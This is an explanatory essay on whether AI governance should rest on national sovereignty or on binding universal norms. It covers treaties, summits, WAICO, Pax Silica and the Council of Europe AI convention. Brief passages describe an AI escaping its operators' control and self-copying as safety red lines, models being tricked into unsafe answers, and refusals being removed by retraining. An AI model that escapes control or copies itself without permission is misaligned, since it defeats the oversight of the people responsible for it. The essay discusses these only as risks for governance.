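# National sovereignty or universal binding norms in global AI governance

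## What AI sovereignty and binding norms mean

Global AI governance is the loose collection of laws, treaties, technical standards and pledges through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Governments disagree about how much of it should be compulsory, and in particular whether other states may hold a government to an AI rule it did not choose. Suppose a hundred countries ban the release of any AI model that has not passed an outside safety test. A company in a country that stayed out of the ban then releases an untested model, and people everywhere can use it within minutes. One side would say that the country broke no promise and that its rules are its own affair. The other would say that the ban protects nobody if companies can avoid it this way, so it must cover every state.

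A binding norm is a rule that a state has a legal duty to follow, usually because it has ratified a treaty. Soft law consists of agreed principles or pledges that carry no such duty. Nearly all international agreements on AI so far are soft law.

### Legal and technological sovereignty

Legal sovereignty is a state's right to decide its own AI rules, including the right to have none. Technological sovereignty is control over the chips, data and models on which AI runs. Politicians call both "AI sovereignty", although a state can have plenty of one and little of the other. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) takes this point from the political scientist Stephen Krasner and illustrates it with nineteenth-century Ottoman rulers, who held full legal title to their territory while foreign creditors ran their customs revenue. In India, a modern example, the government required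 large online platforms in February 2026 to run automated tools against unlawful material. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India that led users to child sexual abuse material. Within a day the government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content. The government had the authority to give this order but did not control the private systems that should have caught the advertisements.

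The legal claim grew out of older arguments about the internet. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces it to a 2010 Chinese white paper, an early statement of China's doctrine of cyber sovereignty. Under this doctrine, each state governs the internet within its borders without outside interference.

Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a hard version of the technological claim, in which a country builds everything at home, from a soft version, in which it buys abroad but keeps enough choice and regulatory leverage to change suppliers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* that almost no country can achieve the hard version, because the supply chain has choke points in many places, from minerals and chips to data and skilled people. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps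 its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them among several partners.

In the European Union, digital sovereignty mostly means control over infrastructure and data. The EU already has legal authority over AI, including an AI Act, but it worries that European companies and ministries rent much of their computing from American firms. Simpson's *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* quotes a study for the European Parliament, which found that this reliance leaves the Union "inherently vulnerable to geopolitically driven coercion". The European Commission has responded by proposing a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services into four tiers according to the sensitivity of the work. Huynh explains that the act would in effect shut non-European providers out of the most sensitive work, while for ordinary work it would mainly require them to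 keep the data in Europe. Part of the reason is the US CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to disclose data they control even if it is stored in Europe. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several critics, mostly from outside the Union, consider the proposal discriminatory.

India has gone further in building its own systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, and its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 in 67 countries. India has eleven, more than any other country, and is among the few with working programmes in computing, models and data. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, it showed two domestic models, Sarvam and Param2. Four months later, at the G7 summit in Évian, Prime Minister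 Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, as DW reported, so India evidently still needed foreign models.

For the African Union, which adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, the pressing shortage is of computing power, skilled staff, and data in African languages. This concern reflects a fear of what many African officials and scholars call "digital colonialism", in which foreign firms collect African data, hire cheap African labour to label it, and sell the finished product back on terms set outside Africa. Differences in funding explain some of the anxiety. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million for a shared computing initiative at the University of Cape Town, and a budget of $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes an African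 "AI factory" initiative that tries to narrow the gap by developing models in African languages and pricing its services in local currencies.

### Sovereignty as a product

Companies are responding to the demand for sovereign AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own. Nvidia now sells "AI factories", pre-designed data centres that a national telecoms operator can run on home soil. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found them in 25 countries and estimated Nvidia's sovereign AI business at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. OpenAI offers local versions of its models through 18 "OpenAI for Countries" initiatives, often with data centres in the partner country to run them. OpenAI still owns the models, and the partner cannot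 inspect or modify the underlying systems.

Such purchases give a country some control. Records stay in the country, and local developers get access to chips they would otherwise have to wait for. But a data centre's owner needs replacement chips every few years, and advanced American chips can require a US export licence. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US controls. Moving to a rival's chips means rewriting large amounts of code. A foreign company that owns the model can also withdraw. OpenAI itself decided to shelve its Stargate data centre project in the United Kingdom. Nvidia supplies the processors in 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS concludes that national data centres shift dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

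That conclusion is slightly overstated. Installed chips keep working during a dispute, whereas a supplier can cut off access to a model on its own servers in an afternoon, so a country that owns its machines at least has more time to respond. Some countries also do without a foreign model. About 40% of the model projects in the index train a model from scratch. These models all lag far behind the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models), but they can be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than a model from Meta's Llama family.

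### How a treaty comes to bind

The law of treaties rests on consent, which a state gives in stages. Negotiators first agree on a text, and a minister or ambassador then signs it. For most major treaties, signing does not yet oblige the state to carry out the treaty, but the state must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. The state then ratifies the treaty by completing whatever its constitution requires (in the United States, the consent of two thirds of the Senate) and formally declaring that it accepts the obligations. The treaty becomes binding only when it enters into force, normally after a set number of ratifications, and it binds only the states that ratified it.

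These stages can take years. The African Union adopted a convention on cyber security and personal data in June 2014, but it needed fifteen ratifications to enter into force and did not do so until June 2023. By then, the technology it covered had changed a good deal.

A state can also limit what it accepts in a treaty. It can use a reservation to exclude or change the effect of a particular clause for itself, as long as the treaty allows this and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose. A declaration lets it state how it interprets a clause or choose between options in the text. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, leaves one of its central choices to such declarations.

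A treaty limits sovereignty in the sense that a state bound by it cannot use its own domestic law to excuse a breach. Making a treaty is also an exercise of sovereignty, as the Permanent Court of International Justice explained in 1923. Germany had refused the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. The judges declined to treat the treaty as an abandonment of sovereignty, because the power to make such commitments is part of sovereignty.

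There are still two objections to relying on consent. A small state's consent may not be fully free if it signs because its trade or aid depends on it. The states that matter most can also stay out. By CNAS's figures, the United States and China hold 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, so a frontier AI treaty would govern very little if both refused to join.

### Rules that arrive without consent

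Customary law is the oldest way for rules to bind states that never ratified them. A custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It binds every state except one that objected persistently while the rule was forming, and a few rules, such as the bans on slavery and genocide, bind even persistent objectors. The United States never ratified the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but it treats many of the convention's provisions as binding custom. No comparable custom exists for AI, where state practice is recent and divided, but older customs still apply. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It is unsettled how far that rule covers a private company's AI model.

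Market access gives companies a reason to follow foreign rules. A developer in Seoul or San Francisco that wants European customers must comply with the EU AI Act, and it may find it cheaper to build one compliant product for the whole world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". The act imposes no obligations on South Korea itself, and the developer can give up the European market, though few large ones can afford to.

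Export controls take away even that choice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to place its two most advanced models under export controls for all locations outside the United States and all foreign persons. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. The United Kingdom asked for an exemption and did not get one. The US government lifted the controls on one of the models, Fable 5, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Legal sovereignty in London and Delhi was intact, since no statute there had changed, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest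 models* that the embargo damaged Washington's own plan to have the world adopt American AI, since it gave allies a reason to look elsewhere.

### Human-rights rules and a safety floor

People who want universal AI norms want two different kinds of rules. One kind, human-rights rules, covers how a state and its companies treat the people under their power, such as whether police may scan every face in a crowd or whether an applicant can contest an automated refusal of a benefit. The harm often stays inside one country, so the case for outside rules depends on the belief that people have certain rights wherever they live. A government that rejects this belief will see such rules as interference in its domestic affairs.

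A safety floor would be a minimum set of rules for frontier AI that binds every state and leaves each free to differ above it. The case for it depends on harm crossing borders. An AI system that helps someone design a pathogen, or that escapes its operators' control, endangers people in countries that had no say in building it. Governments can fear these harms even if they disagree about free speech or policing. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that as powerful models spread, cross-border harm could bring national interests closer to shared safety rules, though the first international reaction to the Anthropic cutoff was alarm about dependence on Washington. A safety floor would also need verification, and checking that a state is complying might require inspectors to enter data centres that hold commercial and military secrets.

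Either kind of norm can include red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that would be prohibited everywhere. Social scoring would be a human-rights red line, and systems copying themselves without permission would be a safety red line.

### What voluntary agreement has achieved

Soft law has had more influence than its legal status would suggest. In May 2019, 42 governments, including the United States, adopted the voluntary AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. China is not a member, but a month later, at the G20, it accepted principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD tracks national policies but cannot penalise anyone. Its definition of an "AI system" still became the model for the definitions in two binding texts, the EU AI Act and the Framework Convention.

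All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Under the Recommendation, which China adopted, states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments report on their own progress, and UNESCO helps them assess their readiness if they ask, but it cannot force them to comply.

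The G7's Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, is aimed at companies. It produced a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. A wider "Friends Group" of countries supports the process. A voluntary reporting framework followed in February 2025, in which companies answer a questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a tracker by a US civil-society group, still listed 25 reporting organisations in May 2026. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, which more than 50 organisations promised to use, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and a school, Fayston Preparatory School. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China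 divide* that the G7 leaders' texts from their June meeting at Évian did not mention the process.

A separate series of summits began in Britain in 2023:

| Summit | Who joined | Who held back | Commitments and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power | A statement on frontier AI risks; no checks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU in the ministers' statement; 16 companies in a separate pledge | China, from the ministers' statement | Companies promised to publish safety frameworks; no official auditor |
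| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India | The US and the UK | Broad principles; no checks |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary initiatives; no checks |

The AI summits left institutions behind. Britain and the United States set up government bodies to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed and formed a network with them. The Seoul pledge prompted companies to publish the conditions under which they would hold back a dangerous model, although several missed the deadline they had agreed to, which was the Paris summit.

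The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 is the most detailed of these voluntary texts. Developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down, and all parties commit to sharing warnings of serious incidents. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. First reports listed six countries and ten companies, though Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) noted that the list was still open. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s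 Paris Call* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. It sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, and developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards, but "competent national authorities" set or recognise those standards, so each government still decides what its own companies must do.

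## China and the United States on national control of AI

China's position on AI grew out of its position on the internet. In December 2015, at a conference in Wuzhen, President Xi Jinping presented cyber sovereignty to an international audience, saying that each country should choose how to regulate its own internet and that none should pursue "cyber hegemony". China already blocked Google, Facebook and Twitter, and the doctrine gave it an answer to critics who regarded this as a human rights violation. The idea also appealed to governments less interested in censorship, because the US government still held a contract over the system that assigns domain names, and Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier how much American intelligence agencies collected from the world's networks.

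### From cyber sovereignty to digital sovereignty

Xi extended the doctrine to AI in October 2023. The sovereignty clause in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is fairly modest, and most democracies could accept it. Under the clause, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. China makes a broader claim near the end, asking for decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Yet in the final clause it supports discussions at the UN "to establish an international institution to govern AI".

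The two clauses are more compatible than they first appear. China supports discussions about an institution without describing its powers, and a body that decides by consensus cannot impose a rule on a member that rejects it. The phrase "policies and practices" also has no limits, so a government could use it to shield anything from its treatment of dissidents to its safety tests for frontier models. China could therefore back a UN body that coordinates against terrorist misuse of AI, a threat the initiative also mentions, while keeping its own censorship and policing off the agenda. China (2025) submitted the initiative again to a UN panel on science and technology in November 2025, so the text is still its policy.

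The Action Plan of July 2025 is more practical. In the translation of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), China names the UN as the "main channel" for helping developing countries catch up, and international standards bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union as the place to write technical standards. It proposes that countries share information about threats and prepare joint emergency responses. It also wants leading AI countries to help others set up platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. This last proposal would affect national control most directly, because regulators would have to trust tests that others had run. But the plan creates no duties, since it only asks countries to "explore", "promote" and "encourage", and it mentions respect for sovereignty in both the opening paragraph and the passage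 on the UN.

In July 2026 China took a position paper to the first full meeting of a new UN forum on cyber security. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) presents digital sovereignty as the successor to cyber sovereignty, which was mainly about a government's right to regulate. Digital sovereignty adds a right to buy. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) states that every country may choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and that "No country should be forced to take sides." This covers legal sovereignty and one part of technological sovereignty, the freedom to pick a supplier. It does not include control over what a country has bought, so a ministry that exercises its digital sovereignty by running entirely on Chinese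 models may still be very dependent on its suppliers.

China comes closest to a universal safety rule in the same paper, where it proposes that countries promote global standards and a global system for testing how risky large models are. Such standards are usually voluntary until a government writes them into a law or a contract. China also insists that "no country should unilaterally impose rules on others", which leaves room for rules that countries agree on. Beijing is therefore open to universal rules if it can consent to each of them. It also wants governments to do the negotiating, since the paper warns against letting the private sector govern in place of states.

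One can find merit in this position without approving of the Chinese government. Countries disagree about speech, religion, privacy and how much risk to accept for the sake of growth, and rules written in Brussels or San Francisco tend to reflect the preferences of people there. Most states have no seat in the G7 or the OECD, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Their priorities also differ. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with few engineers and an unreliable power supply may reasonably think that rules for frontier models address other countries' problems. If countries try different rules, each can also copy what works elsewhere.

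China's doctrine is weak because it gives a people's right of self-determination to whoever governs them. A Chinese citizen who wants different AI rules cannot vote for a party that promises them. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that cyber sovereignty in practice frees digital governance from international human rights law. Beijing usually replies that foreign powers invoke human rights selectively. They often do, which is a reason to distrust foreign pressure but does not explain why China should avoid binding itself. China signed the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

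### What WAICO commits its members to

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos among them. Brazil and South Africa also signed, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month. In August, ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) put the total at 38, citing the South China Morning Post. The Chinese foreign ministry gave the same number in November, according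 to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

The agreement is a treaty and will bind the states that ratify it, but most of its obligations concern running the organisation. Magliveras (2026), who teaches international law at the University of the Aegean, went through it article by article. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, build up skills, align national strategies, rules and technical standards, and support the UN's work. None of the articles Magliveras describes requires a member to test a model, give up a particular use of AI or admit inspectors.

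Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles later without a new treaty. If its members read the agreement that way, the voting rule would be hard to reconcile with China's insistence on consent. WAICO's Council seeks consensus first, but if that fails, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds of the membership. If all 38 signatories joined, a session could open with 26 of them, and 18 votes would carry a decision. However, the functions in the agreement suggest a looser role than lawmaking, and an outvoted member could leave.

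The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China ratified first, in November 2026. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reports that the Russian government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. The low threshold lets the organisation start quickly, but Magliveras warns that with only a few members it would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

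WAICO may influence AI rules more through the technology its members install than through their votes. Veronika Blablová, another expert CEIAS consulted, sees the organisation mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, and expects norms to spread along with Chinese infrastructure and models. ChinaTechNews reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone may run and modify, more than three billion times in six months, against 418 million downloads for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Some studies have found leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, and Blablová thinks WAICO could improve them if it pressed for better testing.

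Russia's position is close to China's. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian grouping to which both belong, agreed to coordinate AI governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", in the words of Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Western sanctions have kept advanced chips from Russia since 2022, which gives it an interest in a body that matches buyers with suppliers. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes both countries, called in July 2025 for AI governance centred on the UN that respects sovereignty and national regulation. The 37 WAICO signatories listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* include seven of the ten BRICS members, but not India, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates. India and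 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on technology supply chains, in early 2026.

### The American reversal

In 2024 the United States was itself promoting global AI norms. That March the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The resolution called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It was nonbinding, but it was based on the idea that some standards apply everywhere. The United States also supported a Chinese resolution on capacity-building in July and signed the Framework Convention in September. President Joe Biden's administration was far less willing to share decisions about hardware. It had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in January 2025 it published a rule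 that sorted countries into three tiers of access to such chips.

President Donald Trump's administration cancelled the tier rule and abandoned the search for global norms, beginning with its refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement. At a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered foreign governments "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to digital sovereignty. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him defining innovation sovereignty as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". He advised countries to specialise and trade with trusted partners instead of trying to build every layer of the technology at home. That is sensible economic advice for most countries, but innovation sovereignty is not legal sovereignty, or technological sovereignty in the usual sense, because a country could have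 it without controlling the chips or models it depends on. The digital sovereignty Helberg attacked also differs from China's version, which concerns the choice of suppliers and does not require a country to make everything itself.

At the same summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and WAICO. Trump told the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the same position at a Security Council meeting and added that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports the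 central argument that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

This is a claim of legal sovereignty and, apart from the reference to elected representatives, is similar to the one Xi made in Wuzhen. The two governments disagree about institutions. China wants the UN at the centre, provided that it leaves domestic policy alone, while the United States wants no global institution to govern AI. The United States still talks to other governments about AI. It sent a White House adviser to the UN dialogue in Geneva, and TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that in July Washington and Beijing were preparing their first official AI talks under Trump.

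There is a serious democratic argument for national control. Voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad AI law, but they cannot remove a UN committee, and in most UN bodies a government that has never faced a free election has the same vote as one that has. A treaty is also harder to correct than a statute. Rules fixed in 2022 would have missed most of what AI now does, and changing them would have required agreement among dozens of governments. The burden of global rules would also fall mainly on the United States. The UN's scientific panel on AI, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, found that the country has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China has about 15%. Americans could reasonably ask why others should vote on limits that would mostly bind American companies, and Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle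 growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

But the same 75% supports the opposite conclusion. If most frontier AI comes from one country, then most of the people it affects cannot vote in the elections that are supposed to hold its makers to account. Kratsios answers that their own governments can regulate AI where they live. National regulation works reasonably well for a chatbot that invades privacy, since a regulator can fine the company or block the service. It does much less against the cross-border harms that a safety floor is meant to prevent, since someone abroad can still use a model to attack a country's hospitals even if nobody sells the model there.

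### Conduct at home and abroad

China's censorship of AI is consistent with its doctrine that each state should decide such matters for itself. Since August 2023, generative AI services open to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under official technical guidance from 2024, developers should draw up a bank of questions that a model should refuse to answer, and check that it refuses at least 95% of those asked in testing. Foreign governments might therefore want to know what Beijing would count as a risk in a global test for large models. They can agree on questions about nerve agents, but few would want to mark a model down for discussing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Chinese models used abroad can also retain these refusals. A user who downloads a model can remove them through further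 training, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but a ministry that installs the model without retraining it may never notice them.

China's own export controls are harder to reconcile with its stated position. In the 2023 initiative it opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and in the 2026 paper it defended each country's right to choose its technology. But in October 2025 it announced controls that would have required foreign companies to get its permission before selling some goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. A month later it suspended them for a year. An older rule, which applies directly to AI, dates from August 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, so the app's Chinese owner needed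 a licence to sell the algorithm to an American buyer. Most foreign users of Chinese AI notice little of this because they can download open models such as Qwen. But Beijing decides whether foreign buyers may have any technology on the list, although the 2026 paper says that kind of choice belongs to the buyer.

The United States never promised to respect other countries' choice of technology, and a state may decide what its companies sell, so American export controls do not in themselves contradict the US position. But the controls also restrict foreign companies. For example, they have stopped factories in Taiwan from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei because the factories use American tools. That is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's advice that each government make laws for its own people. So is Trump's threat in August 2025 to impose tariffs and chip restrictions on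 countries whose digital taxes or regulations, many of them passed by parliaments, discriminated in his view against American companies.

The administration has not always deferred to elected lawmakers at home either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies need one national rule. The main federal policy for frontier models is an executive order from June 2026, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's most advanced models under the export controls that led the company to cut off its customers. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. Blablová suggests in CEIAS that such rapid changes could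 make China look like the steadier partner.

### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The United States is also trying to build its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it founded in December 2025 with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The coalition's declaration is non-binding and concerns supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Ten partners joined at the June 2026 summit, including Germany, the European Union, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. ChinaTechNews counted 25 by August. Tanner and colleagues describe planned Pax Silica awards of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports and customs.

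The AI Opportunity statement, a separate text from the same summit, is also soft law. The United States and 34 other countries signed it to endorse a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department then drafted a letter to warn the signatories against "duplicative initiatives" and tell them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not mention China or WAICO, and officials had not sent it by August 19, 2026, according to ChinaTechNews. Even as a draft, it is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's advice that other governments decide for themselves.

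Such a letter would put Kazakhstan in the most difficult position. The country joined Pax Silica in June, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister and AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The two commitments do not conflict legally. Pax Silica places no obligations on its partners, and WAICO will mainly require dues and attendance once Kazakhstan ratifies the agreement. Kazakhstan also has good reasons to want both. It exports minerals that the American group needs and shares a long border with China, and US export controls delayed its first supercomputer, which showed the risk of depending on a single supplier.

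## The Council of Europe's AI treaty and its exemptions

Pax Silica and WAICO leave governments free to decide how they use AI on their own people. The Council of Europe wrote its Framework Convention, the first binding treaty on AI and human rights, to limit that freedom. The Council is a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, but its members include all 27 EU countries, as well as Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

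International law already protects privacy, equality and the right to a fair trial, whatever technology a government uses, but people find these rights hard to assert against an AI system. Someone who loses a benefit may not know that software made the decision, and the agency holds the information needed to contest it. Voluntary principles help little, because no regulator or court has to apply them. National laws could do more, but many of the people discussed in Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) are migrants and refugees, who usually cannot vote in the country that screens them. A government loses few votes by treating them badly, so the democratic argument for national control is weak in their case. This is the main human-rights argument for binding international norms.

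### Who wrote the treaty

The Council began exploring a treaty in 2019 and opened negotiations in 2022. The EU and eleven non-member states took part: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers. They could speak at the plenary meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. China, India and Russia did not take part.

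Stoyanova (2025) shows in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's drafts became weaker during negotiations. The first draft, from June 2022, applied to both public and private bodies and gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Negotiators had removed nearly all of this by July 2023. The Council keeps governments' positions confidential, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks and interviews.

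### What parties must do

The treaty binds governments and has no direct effect on companies. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. It requires each party to have measures that put principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy into practice. The duties on remedies are more concrete. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the party must ensure that its workings and use are documented. Those affected must get enough information to contest a decision, and they must be able to complain to an authority.

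Parties must also have a framework for managing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. It must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must consider whether to ban certain uses, but it decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, so a government that considers the question in good faith can comply without banning anything.

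Most of the other duties are similarly flexible. A party decides which effects count as "significant", and it can often comply by keeping laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and they assumed that parties are "best placed to make relevant regulatory choices". The Chinese government could accept that phrase, but it could hardly accept the preamble, which condemns arbitrary surveillance and censorship.

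Supervision is mostly domestic. Each party must set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, and give it adequate powers and resources. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party also reports on its actions under the treaty to a Conference of the Parties, which consists of the parties' own representatives. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but it cannot impose penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

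The treaty does not let individuals bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the older European Convention on Human Rights. But the court regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that convention, and Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty's principles could guide it. Case law could then make vague principles more precise, possibly even for Council members that never ratified the AI treaty.

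### Article 3 and four AI systems

Article 3 sets out what the treaty covers. Four examples illustrate its effects: a police face-recognition system, a private company's hiring tool, an intelligence agency's surveillance software and a model still in research.

The police system comes under paragraph 1(a), which applies the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs the system for the police. The explanatory report confirms that the treaty covers ordinary law enforcement unless national security is at stake. The government would have to provide for an assessment of the system's risks and ensure that anyone whose rights the system violated had an effective way to complain. However, the treaty does not prohibit face recognition. The only reservation it permits is for federal states. Under that reservation, the treaty binds the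 central government, which may have to do no more than encourage its states or provinces to follow the rules. This would matter a great deal in the United States, where most police forces are local. Amnesty International cites the New York police, who used face recognition to find a Black Lives Matter activist.

Paragraph 1(b) deals with private companies, including the one that uses the hiring tool. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from private AI, but it can choose how. It must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says may include voluntary ones. Three signatories had made such declarations by October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database:

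| Signatory | Its declaration on private companies | What it would mean for a rejected job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Applies the treaty's principles and obligations | Norway must ensure that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision, and can complain, if the tool significantly affects human rights |
| Ukraine | Takes "other appropriate measures" | Ukraine must address the risk of discrimination, but could try to do so through guidance or an industry code |
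| European Union | Applies the principles and obligations through its AI Act | The act classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires risk management, checks for biased data and human oversight |

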